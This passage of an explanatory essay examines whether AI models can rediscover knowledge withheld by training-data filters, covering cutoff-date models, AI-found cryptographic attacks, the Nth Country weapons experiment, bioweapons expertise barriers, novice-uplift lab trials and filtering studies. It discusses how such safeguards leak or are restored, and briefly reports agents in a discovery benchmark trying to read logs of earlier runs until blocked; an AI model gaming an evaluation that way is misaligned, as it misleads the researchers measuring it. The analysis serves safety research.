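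More leakage can occur when developers turn the raw model into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues used one modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade talkie's replies and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an early version of talkie wrote in listicles. Luo and colleagues took more care with their model, TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913. In its chat training, each answer could contain only words from a particular historical passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

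If talkie produced a good design for a helicopter, a sceptic could reasonably suspect that it had learned from a misdated page. The leaks also give reason to doubt filters in general. Filtering by publication date is about as simple as filtering can be, yet text about the United Nations still got through. A filter for dangerous biology has to make much harder judgements, so a model that appears to have re-derived withheld knowledge may have had a few stray sentences to start from.

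*Time Machine Experiments* cites evidence that telling a modern model to behave as if it were 1930 doesn't reliably remove its knowledge from after that year, especially when that knowledge is indirectly linked to the question.

### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. The theory explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general test of whether an AI system can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

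Nobody has a suitable model for the 1911 test. TypewriterLM has almost the right cutoff, but it has only 7.24 billion parameters and scored below talkie on the school science questions. Its training text is in English, while much of the physics that Einstein worked from was in German. Library books make up more than 98% of that text, and the collection of Royal Society papers about 0.13%.

Zahavy, a researcher at Hassabis's company, expects language models to fail. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) divides reasoning into induction, which finds patterns in data; deduction, which draws conclusions from premises; and abduction, which invents a new explanation for something surprising. Zahavy argues that language models are good at induction and quickly getting better at deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction.

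General relativity is a good case for this argument because little data was left to explain. Newton's laws fitted the observations extremely well, apart from a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost no error to reduce. Einstein got further by imagining physical situations and noticing that acceleration feels just like gravity. Zahavy thinks an AI system would need something similar, such as a model of the physical world that it can run simulations in.

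Zahavy does think a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if it were given the assumptions Einstein had by 1915. It might even avoid a mistake about weak gravitational fields that Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann made in 1913, which delayed Einstein by two years.

The paper argues from a single historical case and doesn't test a model on it, so calling language models "structurally incapable" of the jump goes well beyond the evidence. Even if Zahavy is right, this limit would protect only knowledge that takes a new set of basic assumptions to reach, and withheld knowledge is rarely like that. For example, breaking into a computer system uses principles that textbooks explain. A person asking for help also supplies the goal, so the model doesn't need to identify what is worth looking for. Zahavy himself says models are strongest at the kind of reasoning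 that remains.

### Disguising the history of physics

Modern models were trained on text about Einstein, so a test on them has to hide the answer some other way. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small, similar experiment on an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters. The researchers gave the model five pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and the older aether theory, and asked it to identify which one reinterpreted the evidence. Three pairs came from history, and the researchers constructed the other two.

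When the theories had their usual names, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced every name with a meaningless label, it was right in 48%, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 100% on relativity either way, because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. The paper concludes that on these five episodes the model behaves as though it is recalling the answers.

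Memory doesn't explain the results by episode very well. Accuracy fell from 89% to 64% on the three historical pairs, and from 83% to 25% on the two constructed pairs, for which the model presumably had no history to recall. If memory were the main explanation, accuracy should have fallen more on the historical pairs. Perhaps meaningless labels make any physics problem harder to follow, and the paper notes that renaming things can change a model's results even in primary-school arithmetic. The test also measures whether a model can pick the better of two finished ideas, which is easier than producing one.

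### Results that no training data contained

A result that nobody had found before can't have leaked into the training data. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that one of the company's models, Claude Mythos Preview, found on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the model halved HAWK's key strength in 60 hours, after years of expert review had missed the weakness. Each bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving the strength of a 128-bit key would make it about 18 billion billion times easier to break.

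Anthropic reports that the model worked mostly autonomously, with one researcher, over a week and at a cost of roughly $100,000. The same model also improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, with no human help during the search. A novice with a chatbot subscription could not afford this kind of search, but a government or a large criminal group easily could.

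VP ≠ VNP is a more famous example. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both are sums of products that take one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant, but the theorem states that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the grid. The question had been open since the late 1970s. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote about two AI-written proofs that came out on 23 November, both with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

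Anthropic and OpenAI proved the same theorem on the same day, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that capable systems converge on whatever can be found. Anthropic released its proof first, and the dates alone don't show how much OpenAI's team knew about Anthropic's work, so it is safer to count the two proofs as one discovery. Even one discovery shows that a model can reach an important result that was in nobody's training data. Other such finds have followed, including weaknesses in cryptography that both companies announced in December 2026 without giving details.

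These discoveries were harder than re-derivation in one way, since nobody could assure the models that an answer existed, but easier in another, since the models had learned everything experts had published on the surrounding subject. A filter for dangerous knowledge would remove much of that material too. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, observes that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and extended well-known tools. To keep a model from finding the attack, a developer would have had to remove those tools as well, and nobody has tested whether the model could then have rebuilt them.

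HAWK and VP ≠ VNP are good evidence that a model will rediscover a single missing result if it has all the surrounding knowledge. They are much weaker evidence that it would rediscover a whole missing field. They also don't refute Zahavy, who would call a proof deduction because it starts from accepted axioms.

Both results come from subjects where a computer can check the work. The attack code ran in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that HAWK's designers had provided as a challenge. Lean can confirm that each step of a proof is valid, although not that the steps are making progress. Every fact that a mathematician needs also follows from rules, so nobody has to go and measure anything, as someone must with the beekeeper's gap. In laboratory science, results are harder to check and facts are harder to derive. In the materials test by Uzunoglu and colleagues, for example, models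 given only a description failed to name most of the compounds.

### The missing experiment

The most informative test would be to train a frontier-scale model on data that excludes a subject, then give it time to try to work out that subject by reasoning. Zhao and colleagues considered a smaller version, retraining a model without the target algorithms, but decided it would take too much computing power and left it for future work. Developers have trained smaller models on filtered data, but mainly to test whether someone can still get the excluded knowledge by asking for it or restore it through further training.

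The main problem with the 1911 test is that a 1911 cutoff removes nearly everything ever written, so the resulting model is bound to be weak. Leaving out one subject avoids this because it removes far less text, as O'Brien and colleagues' biology filters show.

An experiment on rediscovery should use a subject that is harmless and easy to check, such as algorithms for finding routes through networks, because a computer can test any program the model writes. The developer would remove textbooks, papers, code and forum posts on the subject from the training data, then question the model to see whether it had still learned any names or standard tricks. The model could run code but not search the web. Researchers would describe the problems by what a solution should achieve, as a person with a harmful aim might, and leave the model to work on them for weeks.

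If the model failed in one run, this would show only that that model could not fill the gap with that amount of computing, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment. Using models of several sizes would show how quickly the time needed to fill the gap falls as models improve, and using wider filters would show how much surrounding knowledge a developer has to remove to delay this by another month. Researchers would also need to score partial progress, so that they had some warning before a model filled the gap.

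## What cannot be learned without experiments and materials?

A model that has to rediscover a route-finding algorithm can test each idea by running a program, but rediscovering beekeeping requires experiments with live bees. Reasoning can narrow down the width of gap that bees leave open, but then somebody has to build hives with different gaps, put colonies in them and check them weeks later. If much dangerous knowledge is like this, the re-derivation argument faces a serious problem. Some of the facts can be settled only by experiment, the experiment takes manual skill, and a person with both the facts and the skill may still be unable to get the materials.

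### The Nth Country Experiment

In spring 1964, the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without using any secret information. Four countries had the bomb at the time, and officials in Washington worried that an unknown number of others would follow. They called this the Nth country problem.

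The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, has compiled the surviving records. The weapon had to be powerful enough to change a small country's standing in the world. The two men could read anything in the open literature and use Livermore's computers, but they had to avoid classified information. They still needed security clearances, because under American law any weapon design would be secret as soon as they created it. A committee supervised them only in writing, because a facial expression could have revealed that they were on the right track.

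Livermore expected the project to take a year, but it lasted three and used about three person-years of effort. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965. Pipkorn left in 1966, and Dobson and Selden finished their draft report that December. In April 1967 they put the final design through a "hypothetical test". They then toured government agencies, presenting their work in the style of the television news.

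Livermore regarded the experiment as a success. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told audiences that this was one of only two unclassified facts about it. Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank saying that the weapon would have made a bang "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, is less sure. Government censors blacked out the conclusions, and in the fragments that remain, two Livermore reviewers call the team's confidence in the weapon's expected power unwarranted. A State Department notice in the 2025 collection repeats the verdict that the design was workable, but gives no reasons. So the experiment shows that a few able people can get a long way towards a design from public sources, but whether they produced a workable one is uncertain.

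Unlike the scientists who built the first bomb, the team knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published research on the physics. Frank also placed them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. But they could have finished much sooner with an easier kind of weapon. They chose a harder one partly because they found the problem more appealing, and the reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

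The main barrier to a weapon was obtaining the nuclear material, not designing the weapon. An appendix to the report estimated that the plants for making the material would cost about $60 million to build. Running them would cost another $10 million a year and take several hundred people, whereas the design had taken three people. The National Security Archive still considers access to this material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. A developer who withholds weapon design from a model therefore restricts only the cheaper part of the work. Making the material stays hard however much the model knows, but that difficulty comes from the physical world and is not a capability limit on the model.

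### Skill that nobody writes down

Frank argued that a country needed more than a design to build the bomb, because even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts and understanding was much harder to transfer. Many people after the war thought instead that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, base their argument on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pass on by practice and not in writing. Their example in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, is riding a bicycle, which nobody teaches by handing a child a long list of instructions. They argue that if weapon designers all died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a sense be uninvented. People could build them again, but only by going through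 something like the original process of invention.

Their best evidence is the first Soviet bomb. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. The Soviets took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

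This is suggestive, but the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so it is hard to tell how much of the four years was spent acquiring skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

Biological weapons are a better test, since the materials and equipment have ordinary uses and are much easier to buy. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that the difficulty of acquiring and sharing expertise stops most programmes. Poor management and organisation held back both South Africa's programme and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because people who must hide their work can't easily learn from each other.

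She also describes her interviews with scientists from the former Soviet and American programmes in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed a new facility with some of its best virologists. Even with training from experts at another facility, they needed about five years to learn weapons work. The Americans, who started from nothing, told her that it took them about two decades. Experience with one organism is little help with the next, so a terrorist group that fails and switches to another has to start again. Part of the difficulty is that biologists judge their work by eye, and may say that cells look "happy" without being able to explain what that looks like.

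One Russian scientist first told her that terrorists could easily make such a weapon. She asked him to go through the process stage by stage, and at each stage he thought of something else they would have to know. By the end he had decided it was not so simple.

These cases show that tacit knowledge can delay even a rich state for years, but not that it can stop one. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), which discusses Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later book, notes that the Soviet programme eventually produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria despite its inefficiencies. Eden also asks whether the book's argument will still hold with newer tools such as gene editing, which may need less skill. And many of the obstacles are specific to humans. Scientists retire, distrust their managers and withhold information from other departments, whereas copies of an AI system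 could share everything they learn.

### Can AI coach a beginner?

One reply to the argument from tacit knowledge is that a model can coach people through the practice. Models have learned a surprising amount of what experienced laboratory workers know. A 2025 test measured how well people and models could identify what had most likely gone wrong in various virology experiments, a skill people usually learn from a senior colleague. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. So at least some knowledge that rarely appears in papers can be put into words.

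A beginner still has to carry out the advice. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomised trial of whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory and five tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the participants were trained in safety and in using AI models, but not in the laboratory work. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

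Nine people completed the three central tasks: four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without.

So few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and its other results slightly favour AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells in a dish, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also split the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling these results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

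The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or chemicals, so the AI group ordered materials sooner but got the order right no more often than the other group. This weakness is unrelated to hands-on skill and is likely to shrink as models improve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments. Other failures look more like a lack of tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see someone do the work and shows that video can capture skills that are hard to describe.

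AI helped beginners far more when they could do the whole task on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores, the novices with AI beat the experts. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model's score on written questions poorly predicts what a beginner can do in the lab. This is a problem for developers who rely on written questions to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold for biology.

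People with some training may benefit more from AI help. In *CRISPR-GPT Turns Novice Scientists into Gene Editing Experts*, Roberts describes two junior researchers who edited genes for the first time using a specialised AI assistant. One edited four genes with about 80% efficiency on the first attempt. But there were only two researchers, neither was a complete beginner, and there was no comparison group.

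Future AI coaches will also see more of what beginners are doing. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models received only what participants typed or uploaded. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes goggles that monitor the wearer's hands with a camera and flash a warning when the wearer reaches for the wrong tube. The trial's models also date from mid-2025, so its results are better read as a starting point than as an estimate of what beginners could do with AI now.

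### Simulated experiments

A simulation can replace an experiment if someone already knows the relevant rules well enough to program them. Weapons laboratories have long relied on simulations, and by 1995 an American design program could run to a million lines. Yet the designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that it did not remove the need for human judgement. Wellerstein adds that American and Soviet designers could trust their calculations because they had calibrated them against thousands of test explosions. Such a program is partly based on past test results, so a newcomer without those results can't simply write another one. The Nth Country team believed that their own design needed no test, but they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, which is more complex, without one.

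Simulation is more useful for practising movements, since programmers understand the physics of picking up a tube much better than the biology of what is in it. *Self-Building Labs* (2026) describes an AI agent that develops skills for a laboratory robot in simulation and on the real robot, then uses the real results to correct the simulation.

When nobody knows the rules, a system has to find them by experiment. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, tested whether models can do this well. The researchers, who work at the British research funding agency ARIA, built five virtual worlds covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. They made up about five rules for each world that do not hold on Earth, so a model could neither remember the rules nor deduce them from real science. The model had up to 24 hours to experiment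 with three to six virtual instruments before submitting a theory.

GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics. Scores had risen greatly over the previous six months.

These figures somewhat overstate the agents' performance. Rowstron and Chadha counted only the best of three runs in each world and did not penalize false rules, so a theory with three true rules and two false ones scored as well as one with only the three true rules. Some agents also tried to read the logs of earlier runs when they could reach them, until the researchers blocked access. Still, the rules were arbitrary, so reasoning alone could not have revealed them, while a system with instruments could discover many of them.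 However, the instruments were virtual, so they gave results immediately and never broke, and no samples spoiled.

### Laboratories that AI systems run

Real instruments are slower, but AI systems have begun to run those too. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory owned by Ginkgo Bioworks. The model proposed experiments and used the results to choose the next ones, which cut the cost of making proteins by 40%. R&D World, a trade publication, reports a total of 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day.

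In a more recent project, experiments revealed a problem that neither the people nor the AI had foreseen. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* reports that on 2 October 2026, the company Molecule.one set Google's Gemini 4 and its own software to look for a new chemical reaction. The systems produced an idea within three days, and on 12 October they planned 384 experiments in half an hour. Chemists checked and adjusted the plan. Most of the experiments failed because two of the starting chemicals were incompatible, but one that happened to leave out the problem ingredient worked. In the next round, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, and by 1 November the team had confirmed that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting materials.

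The whole search took about a month. Cleverer planning might have avoided the failed round, but the search would still have required experiments.

People also still do part of the work. An AI-run laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. The researchers chose a few to test, and humans did some of the physical tasks. *LabVLA* (June 2026), a paper on laboratory robots, still described AI as able to plan experiments while a human operator picked up the pipette. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents and 1% in the wet lab, where scientists handle liquids and living material.

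That may change quickly. *BioAgent* (2026), published in October, tested a robot on manual skills, with 50 trials of each. The robot picked up a pipette every time, while three earlier methods succeeded in 42% to 62% of trials. It used a machine to tighten the cap on a tube in 84% of trials, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. Long procedures are harder than single movements because each movement is another chance to fail. A robot that succeeds in 50 out of 50 trials could still have a true success rate of about 94%, and at that rate it would complete 20 movements in a row only about 30% of the time.

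If robots do become reliable, they will weaken the argument from tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on skill being held by people, who take years to train and eventually die. A robot's skill is software. *Self-Building Labs* turns successful sequences of actions into reusable programs, which a laboratory with similar equipment could presumably copy in an afternoon.

A system doesn't need its own robots to run experiments. R&D World reports that Ginkgo now lets scientists describe an experiment in plain language and get an immediate price for running it in its automated laboratory. A company selling this service can inspect orders and refuse some, but this is a form of control rather than a limit on capability, and it works only if every such company does it.

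### How cheaply can someone check an idea?

OpenAI contrasts biology with mathematics and physics, where people can often evaluate ideas without interacting with the physical world. This difference gives a rough way to compare how long withheld knowledge might stay out of reach in each field.

| Field | How someone checks an idea | Usual wait | What the search needs besides computing |
|---|---|---|---|
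| Mathematics | Run a proof checker | Seconds to hours | Nothing |
| Software | Run the program | Seconds to hours | Sometimes a copy of the system it must work on |
| Biology | Grow something and measure it | Days to weeks | A laboratory, materials, and skilled hands or robots |

In mathematics, nothing outside the computer slows the search. A gap may last until a model can reason well enough to fill it and then disappear within days, as HAWK's reputation did after 60 hours of work by Claude Mythos Preview. Some searches are long even when the answer is easy to check, which is why RSA-260 went unfactored for years. But a developer who withholds a piece of mathematics can't count on a long search unless there is good reason to think no faster method exists.

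Software can also be hard to develop without the right equipment. Someone who wants to attack a power station's control system may be unable to practise on one, and a program that works on a laptop may fail on equipment its author has never seen.

A capability limit should last longer in biology, though how much longer depends partly on how many experiments a laboratory can run at once. In the earlier example of ten missing steps, a system with a 0.2 chance of guessing each step correctly needed nearly a year if it tested one guess a week. A laboratory that tested 384 independent guesses at once, the number in Molecule.one's first plan, would almost certainly find each step in a single round and finish in about ten weeks. More robots would not help much beyond that, because the cells still take a week to grow and each step depends on the one before.

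If the laboratory can check only the finished procedure, a complete success would take almost 490 years on average at the same 384 attempts a week. This delay depends on the system staying bad at guessing. If it had a 0.6 chance of guessing each step correctly, one round of 384 attempts would have about a 90% chance of including a complete success.

The slow pace of experiments also limits only the parts of biology that take place in a laboratory. The novices in Zhang's study improved about fourfold at biology tasks without doing any laboratory work. A developer who withholds biological knowledge from a model should therefore expect the limits on planning and design to fail first, at a pace closer to that of software. The limit on work with living cells should last longer, and how long will depend less on what the model was taught than on who lets it use a laboratory.

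## Does removing knowledge from training work better or worse in larger models?

So far, data filtering has mostly worked better in larger models. We would expect the opposite if better reasoning helps a model fill gaps in its knowledge. In most experiments comparing filtered and unfiltered models, at sizes from 8 million to 5 billion parameters, the filtered model fell further behind on the withheld subject as both grew. Filtered models can still improve at that subject as they grow, only more slowly. Restoring the lost ability took less than $100 of computing in the two cases where someone has priced it. Anthropic looked into filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons and judged it a poor fit.

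### How to build a filter

To withhold a subject, a developer has to find the documents about it among hundreds of millions of others. O'Brien and colleagues, whose filter for weapons-related biology combines a word list with a small language model, went about it roughly like this:

1. They started from examples of what to remove, in their case 24,453 documents that researchers use as a safe stand-in for dangerous biology.
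2. They had a large language model list the key terms in those documents. Any training document with at least two of these terms went on to closer inspection.
3. They trained the small language model to do the inspection, using 198,184 labelled documents. These included both weapons-related and ordinary biology, because telling the two apart is the hard part.
4. They chose a cut-off score. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous material but also throws away more harmless text.
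5. They made up for the removed documents, so that the filtered model would train on as much text as the unfiltered one. In one version they used documents that had passed inspection, which kept up the amount of science.
6. They trained one model on the filtered data and another on the original data, then compared the two on the withheld subject and on everything else.

The inspection took less than 1% as much computing as the training. Withholding a different subject would take far more than another inspection, because the developer would have to train the model again from scratch.

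Their models had 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, but no better than guessing on questions about the withheld biology when shown one possible answer at a time. The team used this format because a model can get 46% right on the ordinary multiple-choice version by always choosing the longest of the four answers. They trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the multiple-choice version, so even that model was weak at the subject.

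Anthropic tried filtering on its own models in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored documents for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and removed those above a cut-off. Filtering lowered a "medium"-sized model's score on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its margin above chance. Scores on ordinary science, coding and prose did not drop significantly.

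One of Chen and colleagues' failures shows how hard the inspection is. They tested several classifiers on artificial documents, and a large model with written instructions on what to flag did best. But when they added it as a second stage after a smaller, specially trained classifier, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

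Neither team reported how the effect changed with the size of the model.

### Withholding medicine, word by word

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content out of the training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, while trying to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects because models this small learn too little about those subjects for a filter to make a measurable difference.

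Researchers compared filtering whole documents with filtering single tokens. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from English documents that quoted a few French phrases, so even short passages can teach a model something. To deal with one sentence about a disease in a news report, a document filter must either discard the whole report or let the sentence through. A token filter can blank out the sentence and keep the rest.

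Like most of the later studies, this one relies mainly on prediction error, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. Rathi and Radford calculated how little computing it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally badly. At the largest size, a model trained with document filtering predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing. With token filtering, the fraction was one seven-thousandth. Both effects were greater in larger models.

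The filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. They could still recognise medical text as medical. When Rathi and Radford taught the models to decline medical questions, the token-filtered model learned this better than the unfiltered one. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training.

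The results depend heavily on accurate labels. When the researchers deliberately added labelling errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. A stricter cut-off could compensate, but it would somewhat weaken the model's other abilities. The researchers also got their labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, which a developer training the world's most capable model could not do.

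### Putting a subject in a removable part

A filtered model can't help anybody with the withheld subject, including doctors and security researchers who have good reasons to ask. To serve them too, a developer has to train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a way to get many such models from one training run.

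If the subject is beekeeping, for example, the developer adds a small group of extra units, called a module, to every layer of the network and reserves it for bees. When the training text is about something else, the main network learns from it as usual. When the text is about bees, the main network still helps to predict the next word, but most of the learning happens in the bee module. During some of the ordinary training, the developer switches on a module at random so that the main network learns to work with and without it. After training, the developer can delete the bee module, which removes most of the model's knowledge of bees, or leave it in for beekeepers.

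*An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary by Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, describes the main network as frozen while the module learns. In the more realistic experiments, however, Roland and colleagues let the main network learn from about half of the text on the reserved subjects. This makes the model better at a subject when its module is on, but also leaves it with more knowledge of that subject when the module is off.

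In one of these experiments, a model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module could be switched on or off, so one training run produced 16 versions of the model. Switching off a module hurt performance on that subject about as much as filtering would have, and general performance hardly changed. A simpler method, which trains a filtered model and then adds a small attachment for each subject, did about as well. But unlike GRAM, it got worse when the researchers switched on several attachments at once.

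GRAM beat filtering when the labels were incomplete. Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, so a filter let the unlabelled half through. The filtered models then predicted text on the withheld subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had done 85% of its training, while the GRAM models did only as well as one that had done 60%. Apparently, once a module has specialised in virology, unlabelled text about viruses mostly changes that module rather than the main network. This could matter a lot in practice, since every real filter misses some of the text it is meant to remove.

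The team then compared models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, both filtering and GRAM left them further behind on withheld subjects, while their general performance kept up. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models get better at virology text mostly by learning ordinary English, which they can learn from any document. Larger models have already learned most of that, so more of their improvement has to come from text about viruses, which filtering removes.

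That explanation is plausible but untested, and the two largest model sizes had only one training run each. Nobody has tried GRAM at frontier scale or checked whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

### Withholding viruses from protein models

Some AI models learn from the amino acid sequences that make up proteins, not from text. Biologists use them to predict how proteins behave. Developers usually publish the weights, which leaves few safeguards other than filtering data before training. The developers of two well-known models of this kind, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viral sequences out of the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested how well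 this works in models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

Filtering again tended to have a larger effect on larger models in three tasks: filling in hidden parts of a protein, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which parts of a protein touch. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones.

A broader filter did more damage, but not proportionally more. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many proteins increased the damage only about 1.6 times. The damage figures are averages, and the effect varied widely between viruses. Most of the damage to predictions about mutations was in one family, the retroviruses, while predictions for some other families hardly changed. A developer worried about a particular virus would have to test the model on that virus.

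Two of the findings bear on whether a model can re-derive what its developer withheld. When the team removed only some families of viruses, the models got worse at those families, even though they had seen many other viruses. So a model seems to need examples of a family to become good at it. But permitted data could make up some of the loss. When the team trained the largest filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original performance at predicting the effects of viral mutations. The same measurements also improved the unfiltered model, though by less, and it stayed ahead.

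### Falling behind while getting better

Maiwald and colleagues scored each model's predictions about mutations by how well its ranking matched laboratory results, with 1 as a perfect match. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models kept 36% of the gain from scale, although the data are compatible with anything from 13% to 60%. On non-viral proteins they kept 99%. The filter barely changed the smallest model's score on viral proteins but greatly lowered the largest model's. The largest filtered model still scored higher on viral proteins than the smallest unfiltered one.

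Measuring the gap in training compute, as Rathi and Radford do, can make a filter seem to get stronger as models grow, even when it adds the same amount of error at every size. This would happen, for example, if a model's avoidable error on medical text halved with every hundredfold increase in training compute and the filter always added 0.25 to that error.

| Computing used in training | Error without filter | Error with filter | Computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly | Slowdown |
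|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 0.5 | 0.75 | About 7 units | About 15 times |
| 10,000 units | 0.25 | 0.5 | 100 units | 100 times |

The filtered model gets better at medicine, with its error falling from 0.75 to 0.5, but the slowdown rises from 15 to 100 because later improvements take much more computing than earlier ones. This effect can't fully explain the figure of 7,000, since Rathi and Radford also found that filtered models improve more slowly on medical text, but it is a good reason not to treat the figure as a measure of safety.

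In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has open weights and around 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot had removed material about hacking from the model's training. The Indian Express reports that the model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the removals.

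The filtered model therefore kept about 90% of the unfiltered version's score. It also failed twice as often, on 19% of the test instead of 9.5%. But Moonshot says that even the filtered model outperformed its predecessor, so hacking ability still rose from one generation to the next.

Moonshot's filter was narrower than the ones in the research papers. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed the material from two later stages of training: mid-training, when a model learns from more carefully chosen text, and reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The web text from the first stage presumably still included a good deal about how attacks work. Moonshot also wanted to keep general coding skills, which overlap heavily with hacking.

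For a developer with a capability threshold, the filtered model's score matters more than the gap between it and the unfiltered model's score. If Moonshot had set a threshold at 60% on its test, both versions would have crossed it.

The share of the gain that remains after filtering also gives a rough estimate of how long filtering delays a capability. Suppose that skill rises at a steady rate and that unfiltered models would reach a threshold in a year. Filtered models that keep 36% of the gain would take about two years and nine months to reach it, and those that keep 80% would take 15 months.

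### What it cost to restore the missing ability

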